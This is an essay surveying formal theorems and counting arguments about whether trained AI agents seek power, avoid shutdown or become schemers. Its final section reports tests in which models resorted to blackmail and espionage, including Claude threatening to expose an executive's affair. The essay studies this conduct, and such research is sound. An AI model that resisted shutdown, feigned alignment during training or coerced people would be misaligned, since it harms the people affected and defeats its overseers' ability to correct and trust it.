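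The paper contrasts a utility maximiser with a "stubborn" procedure that chooses death whatever its setting. The stubborn procedure isn't retargetable, because permuting the utilities doesn't change what it does. The table compares these two with some other procedures, using all six orderings of the utilities 10, 5 and 0.

| Procedure | Orders that favour survival | Orders that favour death | Ties |
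|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the outcome with the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose the outcome with the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random, ignoring the utilities | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Always choose death | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The first four procedures all have a twofold orbit majority for survival, even though one minimises utility and another ignores it. Turner and Tadepalli prove more generally that if a procedure's choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options, and B contains n copies of A, then at least n times as many settings in every orbit favour B as favour A. Such a procedure treats death like any other outcome with the same utility, whereas the stubborn procedure singles death out.

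The technical term is broader than the everyday meaning of "retarget". The random chooser qualifies because no setting makes it favour death, so it meets the condition trivially. A procedure that always eats the cherry can't be steered, but it qualifies for the same reason.

An agent can also favour survival without reliably surviving. Suppose an agent chooses each outcome with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the outcome's utility and T is a "temperature". Raising T makes the choice more random. At T = 1, four of the six orders favour survival, as for a maximiser. At T = 20, all six do, because the choice depends so little on utility that the agent chooses death only 42 per cent of the time even when death has the highest utility.

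Orbit majorities need not even rank three options consistently. Suppose a procedure chooses X, Y and Z with these probabilities in the three settings of an orbit:

| Setting | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Claims of the form "most settings favour B over A" don't always fit into a single order of preference because, as an online commenter on the paper pointed out, they can form cycles. For example, across three settings, X can be more likely than Y in two, Y more likely than Z in two, and Z more likely than X in two.

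### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply these ideas to Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player moves through rooms full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare.

They begin with the player's first move, a choice among five actions that include climbing down a ladder. If each action has its own reward, an agent that takes the action with the highest reward has a fourfold orbit majority for doing something other than climbing down. They prove the same for a simple learner that tries actions for 100 rounds, records the reward from each and then settles on the best. This learner has to explore enough to find the best action. If it explores in a fifth of the rounds, the chance that it never tries that action is at most 0.6 per cent.

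Most reward settings can favour one behaviour when rewards are assigned to actions and the opposite behaviour when they are assigned to final outcomes. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If rewards are assigned to actions, four fifths of the settings in an orbit with five different rewards lead the player to its death. If they are assigned to final outcomes, most settings can favour climbing down, because a living player can reach more outcomes.

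Suppose a reward function assigns a number to every possible screen, and a perfect planner steers the player towards the screen with the highest number it can reach in 1,000 steps. Many more of the reachable screens require leaving the first room than staying in it, because leaving gives access to other rooms, scores and collections of items. If there are at least n times as many, the planner has an n-fold orbit majority for leaving. But most of these reward functions would look like random noise to a person.

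Turner and Tadepalli therefore consider a more realistic family of reward functions, which give a fixed value to each key, sword, torch and amulet that the player holds at the end. A player who stays in the first room can end up with a key or with nothing, while one who leaves can end up with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's value with that of each other item shows that, when all the values are positive, a perfect planner leaves for at least three times as many reward functions as it stays for. Turner and Tadepalli note that it would in fact never stay, because a player who leaves can also end up with both a sword and a key, which is always worth more than a key alone.

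DQN fails the condition because it never finds the first key. It earns zero reward at every step of training, whatever values the designer gives the items, so changing those values cannot change what it learns. It stays in the first room under every setting. When it comes to leaving the room, DQN behaves like the stubborn procedure. Turner and Tadepalli inferred this from DQN's published score of zero.

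An algorithm that explores better could meet the condition. Suppose an algorithm can explore three more rooms, where it can find a sword, and reliably learns to collect whichever item gives the most reward. If it stays in the first room, the key must give more reward than the sword, so swapping the two rewards will make it go to the sword instead. GO-EXPLORE, an algorithm that remembers places it has reached and returns to them before exploring further, had recently solved the game. The paper argues that GO-EXPLORE is probably retargetable across an even wider range of outcomes, but does not prove this.

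Even an agent that explores well needs some reward to learn from. If every item is worth zero, permuting the values changes nothing, and the trained agent will probably stay where it started. The analysis of learning algorithms therefore excludes that case.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| An n-fold retargetable procedure has an n-fold orbit majority | Proved |
| A simple learner with five actions and enough exploration has a fourfold majority against any one of them | Proved |
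| A perfect planner has a large majority for leaving the first room | Proved, given that far more screens require leaving |
| DQN cannot be retargeted out of the first room | Inferred from published results |
| GO-EXPLORE can be | Informal argument |
| A procedure that converges on one with an orbit majority will have that majority itself after a finite time | Conjecture, under mild conditions |
| More impressive learning algorithms are more retargetable | Speculation |
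| Advanced reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking policies for most reward settings | Speculation |

The last claim depends on two others that the paper also labels as speculation. One is that a highly capable agent may pursue goals it represents internally, and the other is that different reward settings would give it different goals. Thorstad objects that this goes well beyond the formal results and needs a detailed argument of its own. The contrast between DQN and GO-EXPLORE supports part of the reasoning, because an algorithm has to be competent before its reward function can direct it to distant outcomes. But competence does not show which goals the agent will learn, or whether it will keep pursuing them outside the game.

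Turner and Tadepalli state that their results do not prove that people will build unaligned AI systems that seek power over the world. They say the results would not apply, or would be less concerning, if the AI is aligned with human interests, if its decisions are not retargetable, or if its decisions are retargetable only over actions and not over final outcomes.

### Goals that fit the training data

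Krakovna and Kramar divide the states of an environment into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. A training-compatible goal is a reward function for which the agent's behaviour on its training data is optimal. In CoinRun, one such goal is to reach the coin and another is to reach the end of the level, since the same actions are optimal for both on every training level.

Suppose the agent now arrives in a new state, where one action shuts it down. The other actions lead to states it has never visited. Some of these are recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them. In this model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it receives a recurrent state's reward at every visit.

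Let r_S be the reward for shutdown and r the reward for one recurrent state. Let V be the number of visits the agent can expect to make to that state, with later visits counting for less. If shutdown is the best choice, then

r_S ≥ V × r.

Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth r and going to the recurrent state worth at least V × r_S. If V is greater than 1, then V × r_S is greater than r (unless both rewards are zero), so shutdown is no longer the best choice. When the discount factor γ is 0.99, a state that the agent can reach in one step and stay in has V = 100.

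The agent visited neither state in training, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new reward function is still training-compatible. This follows only if rewards in unvisited states had no effect on which actions were best in training. If the agent could have reached one of those states from a training level, moving a large reward there might have made a different action optimal.

If n recurrent states have V greater than 1, there are n such swaps. Each one moves the high shutdown reward to a different state, so no two of them produce the same goal. If a goals in an orbit favour shutdown, at least na goals favour avoiding it. The share that avoid shutdown is therefore at least

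na / (a + na) = n/(n + 1).

With n = 9, at least 90 per cent of the goals lead an agent to avoid shutdown. If training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, the trained agent will therefore avoid shutdown with a probability of at least 90 per cent. A uniform draw is impossible if rewards can be arbitrarily large, but possible if, for example, they all lie between 0 and 1.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and call for research on how likely they are to hold:

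- The agent learns a goal in training, which they model as a reward function.
- Training picks this goal uniformly at random from the compatible set.
- The agent cannot reach any training state from the new state.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- There are finitely many states and actions.

Some of these assumptions matter more than you would guess from the figure of 90 per cent. Suppose the agent can reach each of nine states in one step and stay there, γ is 0.99, and all ten rewards are independent and uniform over some range.

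| Range of rewards | How often shutdown pays | Probability that shutdown is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | At every step, like the other states | 10 per cent |
| 0 to 1 | Once | About 1 in 10¹⁹ |
| −1 to 1 | Once | 0.2 per cent |
| −1 to 0 | Once | 96 per cent |

In the first row, the ten states are equally likely to be best, which gives exactly the share that the theorem guarantees. In the second, shutdown is worth choosing only if its reward is at least 100 times that of every other state. In the last row, every state has a negative reward, and shutdown is usually best because the agent receives its penalty only once. The assumption that no reward is negative is therefore essential. An agent that is penalized at every step has a reason to stop early, and designers sometimes add a small penalty per step to encourage speed.

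In the model, the shutdown state is also one that the agent never visited, so the model doesn't cover an agent whose developers trained it to accept shutdown in situations like the new one.

### Does training pick goals at random?

Turner objected to the uniform draw when Krakovna posted the work online. He said researchers already knew it described trained networks poorly in at least some typical cases. His example was a network that steers a mouse through mazes to cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

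The training data barely limit what a compatible goal can reward in the new mazes. One such goal, for example, rewards the mouse only for standing in the bottom-left square. Most of these goals would not lead the mouse reliably to the cheese or to the top right, so the observed behaviour would be very unlikely if the goal were drawn uniformly from them. Turner instead expected the network to develop motivations related to things that had regularly accompanied reward. Before seeing the results, he predicted that the mouse would tend to go to the top right and search more strongly for cheese once it was there.

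Krakovna agreed that the assumption was strong and might not hold. She said the work was about standard reinforcement learning and was not meant to apply to large language models. She also accepted that the compatible set does not generally predict how a network will behave in new situations, but she claimed that power-seeking can be predictable even when the rest of an agent's behaviour isn't. She thought the motivations Turner described were themselves a kind of training-compatible goal, and that an agent with them would probably still show some tendency to seek power.

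Another commenter argued that the result applies to any network that behaves as if it were optimising a reward function, even if the network doesn't explicitly contain one. Turner replied that people can nearly always find such a function after the fact, so the test is whether the assumption predicts behaviour in advance. He accepted that power-seeking follows from the paper's assumptions, and he still expected it from agents that pursue goals, but he did not think the paper gave a valid reason to expect it.

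The maze experiment is good evidence that training does not draw goals uniformly at random, but the theorem also holds under the weaker assumption that training is equally likely to produce a goal and any version of it with the shutdown reward swapped. The experiment did not involve shutdown, so it does not test this symmetry directly. But it suggests how the symmetry could fail, since what a network pursues in new situations depends on what it encountered in training.

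Suppose the shutdown state gives its reward at every step and there are nine other states. If training is equally likely to give the highest reward to any of the ten, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is 90 per cent. If training is nine times as likely to give the highest reward to shutdown as to any particular one of the others, that probability falls to 50 per cent. A bias against shutdown would raise it above 90 per cent. The theorem does not establish the size or direction of the bias.

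### Turner's reassessment

Turner's objection followed from a broader change in his views. In 2022 he argued that reward is not the optimization target of a trained agent. He was mainly discussing policy-gradient methods, in which reward determines how strongly each update changes the network. Suppose a robot receives a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot was not thinking about the reward when it acted, the update gives it no particular reason to start wanting reward. Turner and Tadepalli added a footnote to warn that "reward function" is only a loose description of a trained agent's goals.

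One critic replied that even a simple training method can produce a network that has learned to plan, and that its planning may be aimed at reward. Turner later withdrew one of his arguments, which assumed that an agent would learn about reward too late for the idea to shape its goals. Language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously.

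Experiments have since given mixed results. In July 2026, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI reported a test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions with more reinforcement learning chose what the grader wanted more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. Whether training produces agents that care about reward may therefore depend on the model and how its developers train it.

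Neither result would justify relying on a simple count over reward functions. If agents do not adopt the reward function as their goal, the count does not cover their actual goals. If they come to want reward itself, they may all have much the same final goal, no matter how their designers assign the rewards.

Turner has become increasingly critical of his own theorems. When he announced the paper with Tadepalli, he wrote that it had a chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes, unlike the 2021 paper. He later added warnings to his informal introduction to the 2021 theorems and to the follow-up post. In the exchange with Krakovna, he said he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on this work and sometimes fantasised about retracting one or both papers. Turner (2024) joked in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that he was something of an expert on irrelevant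 counting arguments because he had written two papers on them.

None of this identifies a mistake in the proofs, and Turner did not conclude that advanced AI is safe. In his 2024 essay, he still worried about people deliberately turning AI models into agents and giving them large-scale projects, and about competitive pressure to automate economic decisions.

### Settings of a training process

Turner and Tadepalli's analysis of learning algorithms treats retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policies it produces. "Most" therefore ranges over settings of the process, usually reward functions, with equal weight for each member of an orbit, and not over the AI systems that people have trained. In Krakovna and Kramar's analysis, "most" ranges over the goals that fit one agent's training. This bears on the goal the agent will have only if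 we assume that its goal is drawn uniformly from that set.

Thorstad distinguishes two readings of such claims. On an internal reading, they describe how a particular agent will behave. But an agent acts on its actual reward function, or on its uncertainty about that function, so the permuted versions don't affect its choice. On an external reading, the claims describe what would have happened if the designers or the environment had been different. They are then relevant to risk only if something like a permuted reward function could easily have arisen, which Thorstad says needs an argument.

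Suppose a laboratory trains ten agents with a procedure for which 90 per cent of the settings in every orbit lead to shutdown avoidance. If the laboratory picks each setting at random from an orbit, it should expect about nine agents to avoid shutdown. If its engineers write the ten reward functions themselves and test the results, anywhere from none to ten could avoid it. The theorem does show that most settings will not produce agents that accept shutdown, so the engineers have to find settings that will.

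Some researchers now try to measure directly which traits training favours. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Such measurements could show how much weight a real training process gives to different traits.

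## Counting arguments about trained neural networks

Another group of arguments relies on counting the networks that training could produce. Many networks can do equally well in training, and if most of them have dangerous goals, the reasoning goes, training will probably produce a dangerous one. The result depends on whether one counts goals, functions, programs or parameter settings.

### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

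In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines whether an advanced AI might behave well in training to gain power later. He calls such a system a schemer. In the most common version of the story, the system understands that it is in training and has a goal that extends beyond the current training episode. It performs well so that training will not change that goal.

His example is a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins during an episode. A model could score well because it wants the coins, because it wants something that closely tracks them, or because it wants reward itself. It could also be a schemer that wants something else and collects coins as a means. The strict counting argument then runs as follows:

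1. The models that score well without scheming need fairly specific goals.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as maximising paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, provided that scheming is a good way to promote it.
3. More of the high-scoring models are therefore schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

Carlsmith notes that "more" in the third step is loose, because the space of possible goals seems infinite and needs a measure. He also doubts the step from 3 to 4, which assumes that training is equally likely to select any of the high-scoring models. People often go wrong by ignoring how strongly a process selects, since factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car.

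In another of his examples, Bob lives in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. The number of restaurants is weak evidence about where he ate, since he might prefer Mexican food. Similarly, training might favour one class of models, however many members the other classes have.

Carlsmith also supposes that there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming one. Developers usually train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters a little to reduce the error on a batch of examples. If each step can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel the schemers' numerical advantage, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. But the steps can cancel this advantage only if they favour non-schemers, and both kinds of model score well by assumption. Carlsmith's main reason to expect training to favour non-schemers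 is that schemers have to do extra reasoning, which may lower their performance.

Carlsmith is instead persuaded by a weaker argument, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so without a good reason to think that training avoids them all, scheming deserves substantial weight. The number of goals matters because it makes scheming a plausible hypothesis in the first place. Carlsmith would not give the same weight to the possibility that a model behaves well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled. After considering other factors too, he put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for goal-directed models that understand their situation and are trained with standard methods.

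Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on a broader argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As *IABIED Book Review* (2026) recounts, they hold that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. The book's online resources say an AI might pursue something other than what its developers trained it to pursue because "there are many ways to perform well in training." This can happen without scheming, and the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin had also learned one of several goals that fitted its training.

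### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ordinary networks. A network overfits when it matches its training data but fails on new data. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while an overfitted network can do almost anything on new inputs. More functions therefore overfit than generalise, so by the strict argument, training should produce a network that overfits.

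They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that give the right answer on all the training examples is therefore

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

On average, these functions get only about 0.005 per cent of the other problems right. Fewer than one in 10^184,000,000 get more than half of them right. Yet the trained networks did generalise to new problems. The function count also suggests that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions, but wider networks usually generalise better.

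Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, so an inability to represent such functions doesn't explain why networks generalise. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by "poisoning" networks, which means adding a term to the training objective that rewards failure on a separate set of examples. The poisoned networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53 per cent on new data, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent, even though many of the bad networks were close by in parameter space.

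The parallel refutes the rule that a trained network probably has any property shared by most functions that fit its training data. It doesn't show that scheming is unlikely, because a rule that fails in one case can still give a true conclusion in another.

Belrose and Pope also argue that the principle of indifference can't justify spreading probability evenly over goals. They think training is unlikely to produce a separate "goal slot" and that a goal is mostly a way of summarising behaviour, so they reject the reply that goals are a natural choice because they cause the rest of an AI's behaviour. Their example is a hospital system that generates many plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the system searches harder, they expect it to find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever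 and never operating, but they don't expect it to plot against the hospital. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

### What follows from the failure to overfit

Carlsmith replied that before anyone had trained large networks, it would have been reasonable to give overfitting substantial weight. The fact that it rarely happens is evidence about scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also makes schemers less likely. Suppose Bob's city has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and we learn that he played golf last week. We would have guessed wrong by counting venues, but we learn little from that mistake about where he eats.

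A schemer also differs from an overfitted network, which has learned nothing that carries over to new data. The schemer pursues the same goal during training and after it, and changes its behaviour because its opportunities have changed. Carlsmith therefore asked which property generalising networks have and schemers lack. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but it might favour schemers.

He also objected that critics of indifference need some other way to reason from ignorance. If one of a town's 1,000 inhabitants is a murderer, it seems right to give each inhabitant a roughly one in a thousand probability of being the murderer. One of the essay's authors replied that a detective would do better to use whatever is known about the inhabitants. Even without such information, the individual is the natural unit in a murder case, because we care about convicting the right person, but there is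 no equally natural way to divide up the space of goals.

There is more direct evidence against the broader argument from many possible goals. A reader of the essay pointed out that researchers fixed the CoinRun agent by moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training levels. Countless strange rules would still have fitted the new training data, but the agent learned to go to the coin. Another reader replied that unwanted generalisations still vastly outweigh wanted ones under any reasonable weighting of networks, but gave no calculation. The first reader asked why that reasoning would not also rule out the successes of deep learning. For example, language models follow instructions in many languages even when they learned to do so from English examples.

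### Counting programs

Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper that introduced the modern idea of scheming, agreed that counting functions is a mistake. He said his own arguments count the ways of implementing a function, such as programs or settings of a network's parameters. A simple function has far more implementations than a complicated one. For example, a programmer can add any number of useless comments to a short program that draws a straight line, and each version still draws the line.

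Suppose the training data are 100 numbers, each labelled odd or even, and we choose a program by tossing a coin for each of its 1,000 bits. If 30 bits are enough to specify the odd-even rule and the other 970 can take any values, programs that implement the rule make up 2^−30 of all programs. A program that memorises the data needs 100 bits for the labels and perhaps 20 more for instructions. Its other 880 bits can determine arbitrary answers for other numbers, so all such programs together make up 2^−120 of the total. We are therefore 2^90 times as likely to choose the true rule as a memoriser, even though the memorisers compute far more functions.

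The memorisers are outnumbered in a count of programs because they have to store the training answers. Their arbitrary behaviour elsewhere doesn't reduce their number, since every setting of the spare bits adds another memoriser to the count. Like a program that generalises, a schemer doesn't have to store the training answers, because it can work out which answers will serve its goal. The overfitting parallel therefore refutes the argument from counting functions but leaves open whether a count of programs would favour schemers.

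### A network with three parameters

Counting parameter settings works similarly. Consider a network with a single neuron and two inputs, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if vx + wy + b is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. If we draw v, w and b independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, regions of parameter space with equal volume are equally likely, but the 16 possible functions of the two inputs are not.

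| Function | How many there are | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0, or always 1 | 2 | 27.1 per cent |
| Functions such as "x", "x or y" and "x but not y" | 10 | 4.2 per cent |
| "Both inputs are 1" and its opposite | 2 | 2.1 per cent |
| "Exactly one input is 1" and its opposite | 2 | 0, because one neuron can't compute them |

Suppose the training data give an output of 1 for the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and leave out (1, 1). Two functions fit these data, "always 1" and "not both", which outputs 0 for (1, 1). Counting each function once makes them equally likely. Counting the network's parameter settings gives a different result. The network fits the data exactly when b is positive and both v and w are greater than −b. For a given b, these settings of v and w fill a square of area (1 + b)², and the ones that produce "not both" fill a triangle of area b²/2 inside it.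 Averaged over the positive values of b, the square's area is 7/3 and the triangle's is 1/6. That leaves 13/6 for "always 1", which is therefore 13 times as likely as "not both".

These odds depend on the architecture. If the network were a lookup table with a separate parameter for each input pair, the three training examples would not constrain the output for the fourth pair, and the odds would be even. The odds also depend on the measure. If b ranges only from −0.1 to 0.1, the odds in favour of "always 1" rise from 13:1 to 661:1.

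A bias towards simple functions helps only when the correct function is simple in the same way. If the correct rule is "not both", 13 out of 14 settings that fit the training data get the missing case wrong. Networks generalise well on many practical tasks, so their biases must suit those tasks. This doesn't show that the same biases suit the goals developers have in mind.

Turner doubted that Hubinger had been counting parameter settings. In a 2022 talk, Hubinger had said that there is essentially only one model of a certain perfectly aligned kind, but many parameter settings give exactly the same behaviour. A layer of 100 different neurons, for instance, can be reordered in more than 10^157 ways without changing the network's output. Hubinger replied that the talk had presented the argument only at a high level. Belrose suggested basing the count on the neural network Gaussian process,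 a mathematical description of the functions that extremely wide random networks compute. Hubinger liked the idea but warned that it is hard to get from such low-level properties to something like deception, and neither of them produced the count.

### Sampling networks and measuring volumes

Even a correct count of parameter settings would predict the results of training only if gradient descent selects networks roughly in proportion to the volume they occupy. Researchers call this the volume hypothesis. One can test it by finding networks without gradient descent. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues used a procedure called Guess & Check, which draws parameters at random until it finds a network that fits the training data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) reports that these networks generalised much as trained ones do, at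 least on the very simple tasks that Chiang and colleagues tried. The method is impractical for harder tasks. If a random network has an even chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, finding one that fits 40 examples takes about a trillion guesses.

Other work supports parts of this view. Mingard and colleagues (2021) found evidence that gradient descent is roughly as likely to produce a given function as sampling random networks and keeping those that fit the data. Teney and colleagues (2024) found that randomly initialised networks tend to compute very simple functions.

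Scherlis and Belrose developed a way to estimate volumes for networks that are too rare to find by random sampling. Starting from a trained network, they move in a random direction through parameter space until the network's output probabilities differ from the original's by more than a small threshold. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to estimate the size of the region where networks behave similarly. Weighting this region by the distribution from which developers draw a network's initial parameters gives the probability that a random draw would land in it.

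The main difficulty is that random sampling nearly always misses the few very long directions that can contribute most of the volume. A simple average therefore usually underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling more often in flatter directions, where the network's behaviour changes slowly.

| Network | Parameters | Task | Result |
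|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 4,810 | Handwritten digits | Sampling flatter directions gave larger, more accurate estimates |
| ConvNeXt image classifier | 3.4 million | CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs | A poisoned network ended up with a smaller volume than a normal one |
| Pythia language model | 31 million | Predicting text | The volume shrank during training, to about one part in 10^360,000,000 |

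The poisoned network had a larger volume than the normal one for much of its training. Its volume fell below the normal network's after about 30,000 steps, around the time its performance on new images became much worse. This fits the idea that overfitted behaviour is more complex and occupies less of parameter space.

But each estimate covers the region around a single network. Finding out whether poisoned networks are rarer than normal ones as a class would require adding up the regions around all of them, and many small regions can add up to a large total. The same problem arises with schemers, which are numerous according to the counting argument.

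Precision is also a problem, because an error of one part in ten million in the Pythia exponent changes the probability by 36 orders of magnitude, more than the 2^100 advantage in Carlsmith's example (about 30 orders of magnitude). Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They also think the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, in which training samples exactly in proportion to volume and fit, is probably false for real networks. They suggest measuring the share of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour, since this is almost exactly the probability that training produces it.

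None of these experiments involved networks that might scheme. The largest model had 31 million parameters, while Carlsmith's estimates use a model with a trillion, about 30,000 times as many.

### Whether simplicity favours schemers

If training favours simple networks, schemers may have an advantage, because training can give them whichever long-term goal is simplest. Carlsmith tried to estimate the size of this advantage. Any capable model has to understand concepts such as honesty and reward, whatever its goals, so a simpler goal reduces only the number of parameters needed to point to a concept as the goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer with the simplest possible goal saves about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

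Carlsmith considers a saving of 50 bits negligible, and it is if simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other uses. But in a uniform count of programs, that saving makes something 2^50 (about a million billion) times as likely. Whether the advantage is trivial or overwhelming therefore depends on how training responds to simplicity.

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent. In the commenter's example, many programs begin "the goal is" and continue with some arbitrary word, but only one continues with "helpfulness". A program that takes its goal from whatever happens to be in memory is likewise shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. As with the memorisers, the bits that specify an arbitrary goal do not penalise schemers as a group.

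Suppose it takes g bits to specify a goal that scores well without scheming, and s bits to add whatever a schemer needs beyond the abilities both kinds of model share. If nearly any goal would motivate scheming, schemers outweigh non-schemers by a factor of roughly 2^(g − s). If g = 50, the odds are about a billion to one in favour of schemers when s = 20, and about a billion to one against them when s = 80.

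The commenter thought that s would be small for a powerful AI, because training has already given such a system the ability to plan and deceive, whatever its goal is. But the commenter accepted that if a system can't scheme at all, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of danger. Carlsmith expects the disadvantages of the extra reasoning to outweigh the benefit of a simpler goal. One disadvantage is that a schemer spends time repeatedly checking whether to behave well or act on its own goal, and a count of program length ignores running time.

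Carlsmith also points out that if training selects strongly for simple goals and schemers can have any goal, we should expect schemers with the simplest goal. Oddly, that might be something like maximising hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Most people who worry about scheming expect goals more closely connected to the training tasks. If such a connection makes a goal simpler to learn, it also makes the goals that developers intended simpler to learn.

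"Simplicity" also needs a definition. A program's length depends on the programming language, and changing the language can alter the comparison by more than the few dozen bits at stake. The Levin bound, a theorem sometimes used to connect simplicity with random networks, states that the probability of a function f is at most about 2^−K(f), where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. Carlsmith suspects that the bound is nearly uninformative because it seems to hold for any distribution over parameters. He finds the experiments more informative because they use practical measures of complexity and still show that simpler functions are more common in random networks.

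### The cost of swapping two values

In 2021, Turner used simplicity in a different way, to argue that a preference for simple goals can't make power-seeking goals negligible. Take a program that computes a reward function for which shutdown is optimal. Add an instruction that swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for some other end state, and the new program describes an agent that avoids shutdown. If the instruction adds k bits, and each extra bit halves a program's weight, then

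weight of the swapped version ≥ 2^−k × weight of the original.

Turner first presented k as a constant independent of the environment. He later corrected this, because the program also needs enough information about the environment to find a suitable swap. Naming two out of 1,000 states takes about 19 bits, so k = 20 is optimistic. The swapped version's weight is then at least 2^−20 (about one millionth) of the original's. This rules out a weight of zero but is compatible with a very small risk.

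The bound improves if there are many different swaps:

| Number of unsafe variants | Extra bits for each | Guaranteed combined weight, compared with the safe original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 999 | 20 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 999 | 10 | 98 per cent |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 100 per cent |

The second and third rows describe an environment with 1,000 end states, where shutdown can swap with any of the other 999. Ten bits are enough to identify the other state, but if the instruction to swap takes another ten, the guaranteed weight falls from 98 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The guaranteed weight cannot exceed 100 per cent, because k bits can specify at most 2^k variants. Swapping alone therefore can't show that the unsafe variants of a simple safe goal outweigh it.

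The true weight of the unsafe goals may be much larger, since many of them may have short descriptions of their own. Turner called his bound weak and expected it to be loose by several orders of magnitude. But undoing a swap takes the same number of bits, so for any particular pair of goals, the safe version also has at least 2^−k times the weight of the unsafe one. We can't tell which of the two is more likely if we know only that they are about equally complex.

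Training can also change the comparison. If developers train the agent on shutdown scenarios, the two goals lead to different actions, and the training results can favour one goal over the other by far more than 20 bits.

### The premises still missing

Someone who argues from the number of possible schemers needs a weighting of trained networks in which schemers have a large share, and a reason to think that real training follows it. In terms of the comparison above, they have to show that s is smaller than g for an actual training method. The hazy argument specifies no weighting, so it gives no particular probability. It can justify investigating the possibility of scheming, but Carlsmith's 25 per cent rests on his judgement about the other considerations. The broader argument about unintended goals similarly needs the premise that most of the goals training favours are ones the developers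 did not want, even after they correct the failures they find.

Belrose and Pope need evidence that training works against scheming in particular, because refuting an argument for scheming does not by itself justify a probability of 0.1 per cent. Their first main reason is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard for them. Their second is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape.

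The first reason is weaker for current models, which can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The second may depend on how a network represents its inputs. A network that has learned to distinguish two situations can represent them as far apart even if they look almost alike to a person, and a smooth function of that representation could still give very different outputs for them.

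## How often tested models seek power

Researchers can also put trained models in situations where power would be useful and record how often the models seek it. Unlike estimates of parameter volume, these tests use the systems that developers build, and they measure a frequency instead of counting possible goals. But that frequency applies only to the population the test sampled.

Running one prompt many times samples the randomness in how a model picks its words. If a model seeks power in 30 of 100 runs, the 30 per cent rate applies to that prompt, and the rate on another prompt could be zero. Running many prompts samples situations, testing models from several companies samples models, and repeating the training with different random seeds samples the results of a training procedure. None of these methods samples deployments, the tasks that people actually give to AI systems.

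### Elicited cases

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tests covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's summary. In simulated scenarios, models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when this was necessary to pursue their goals. In one case, Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair to his wife and superiors.

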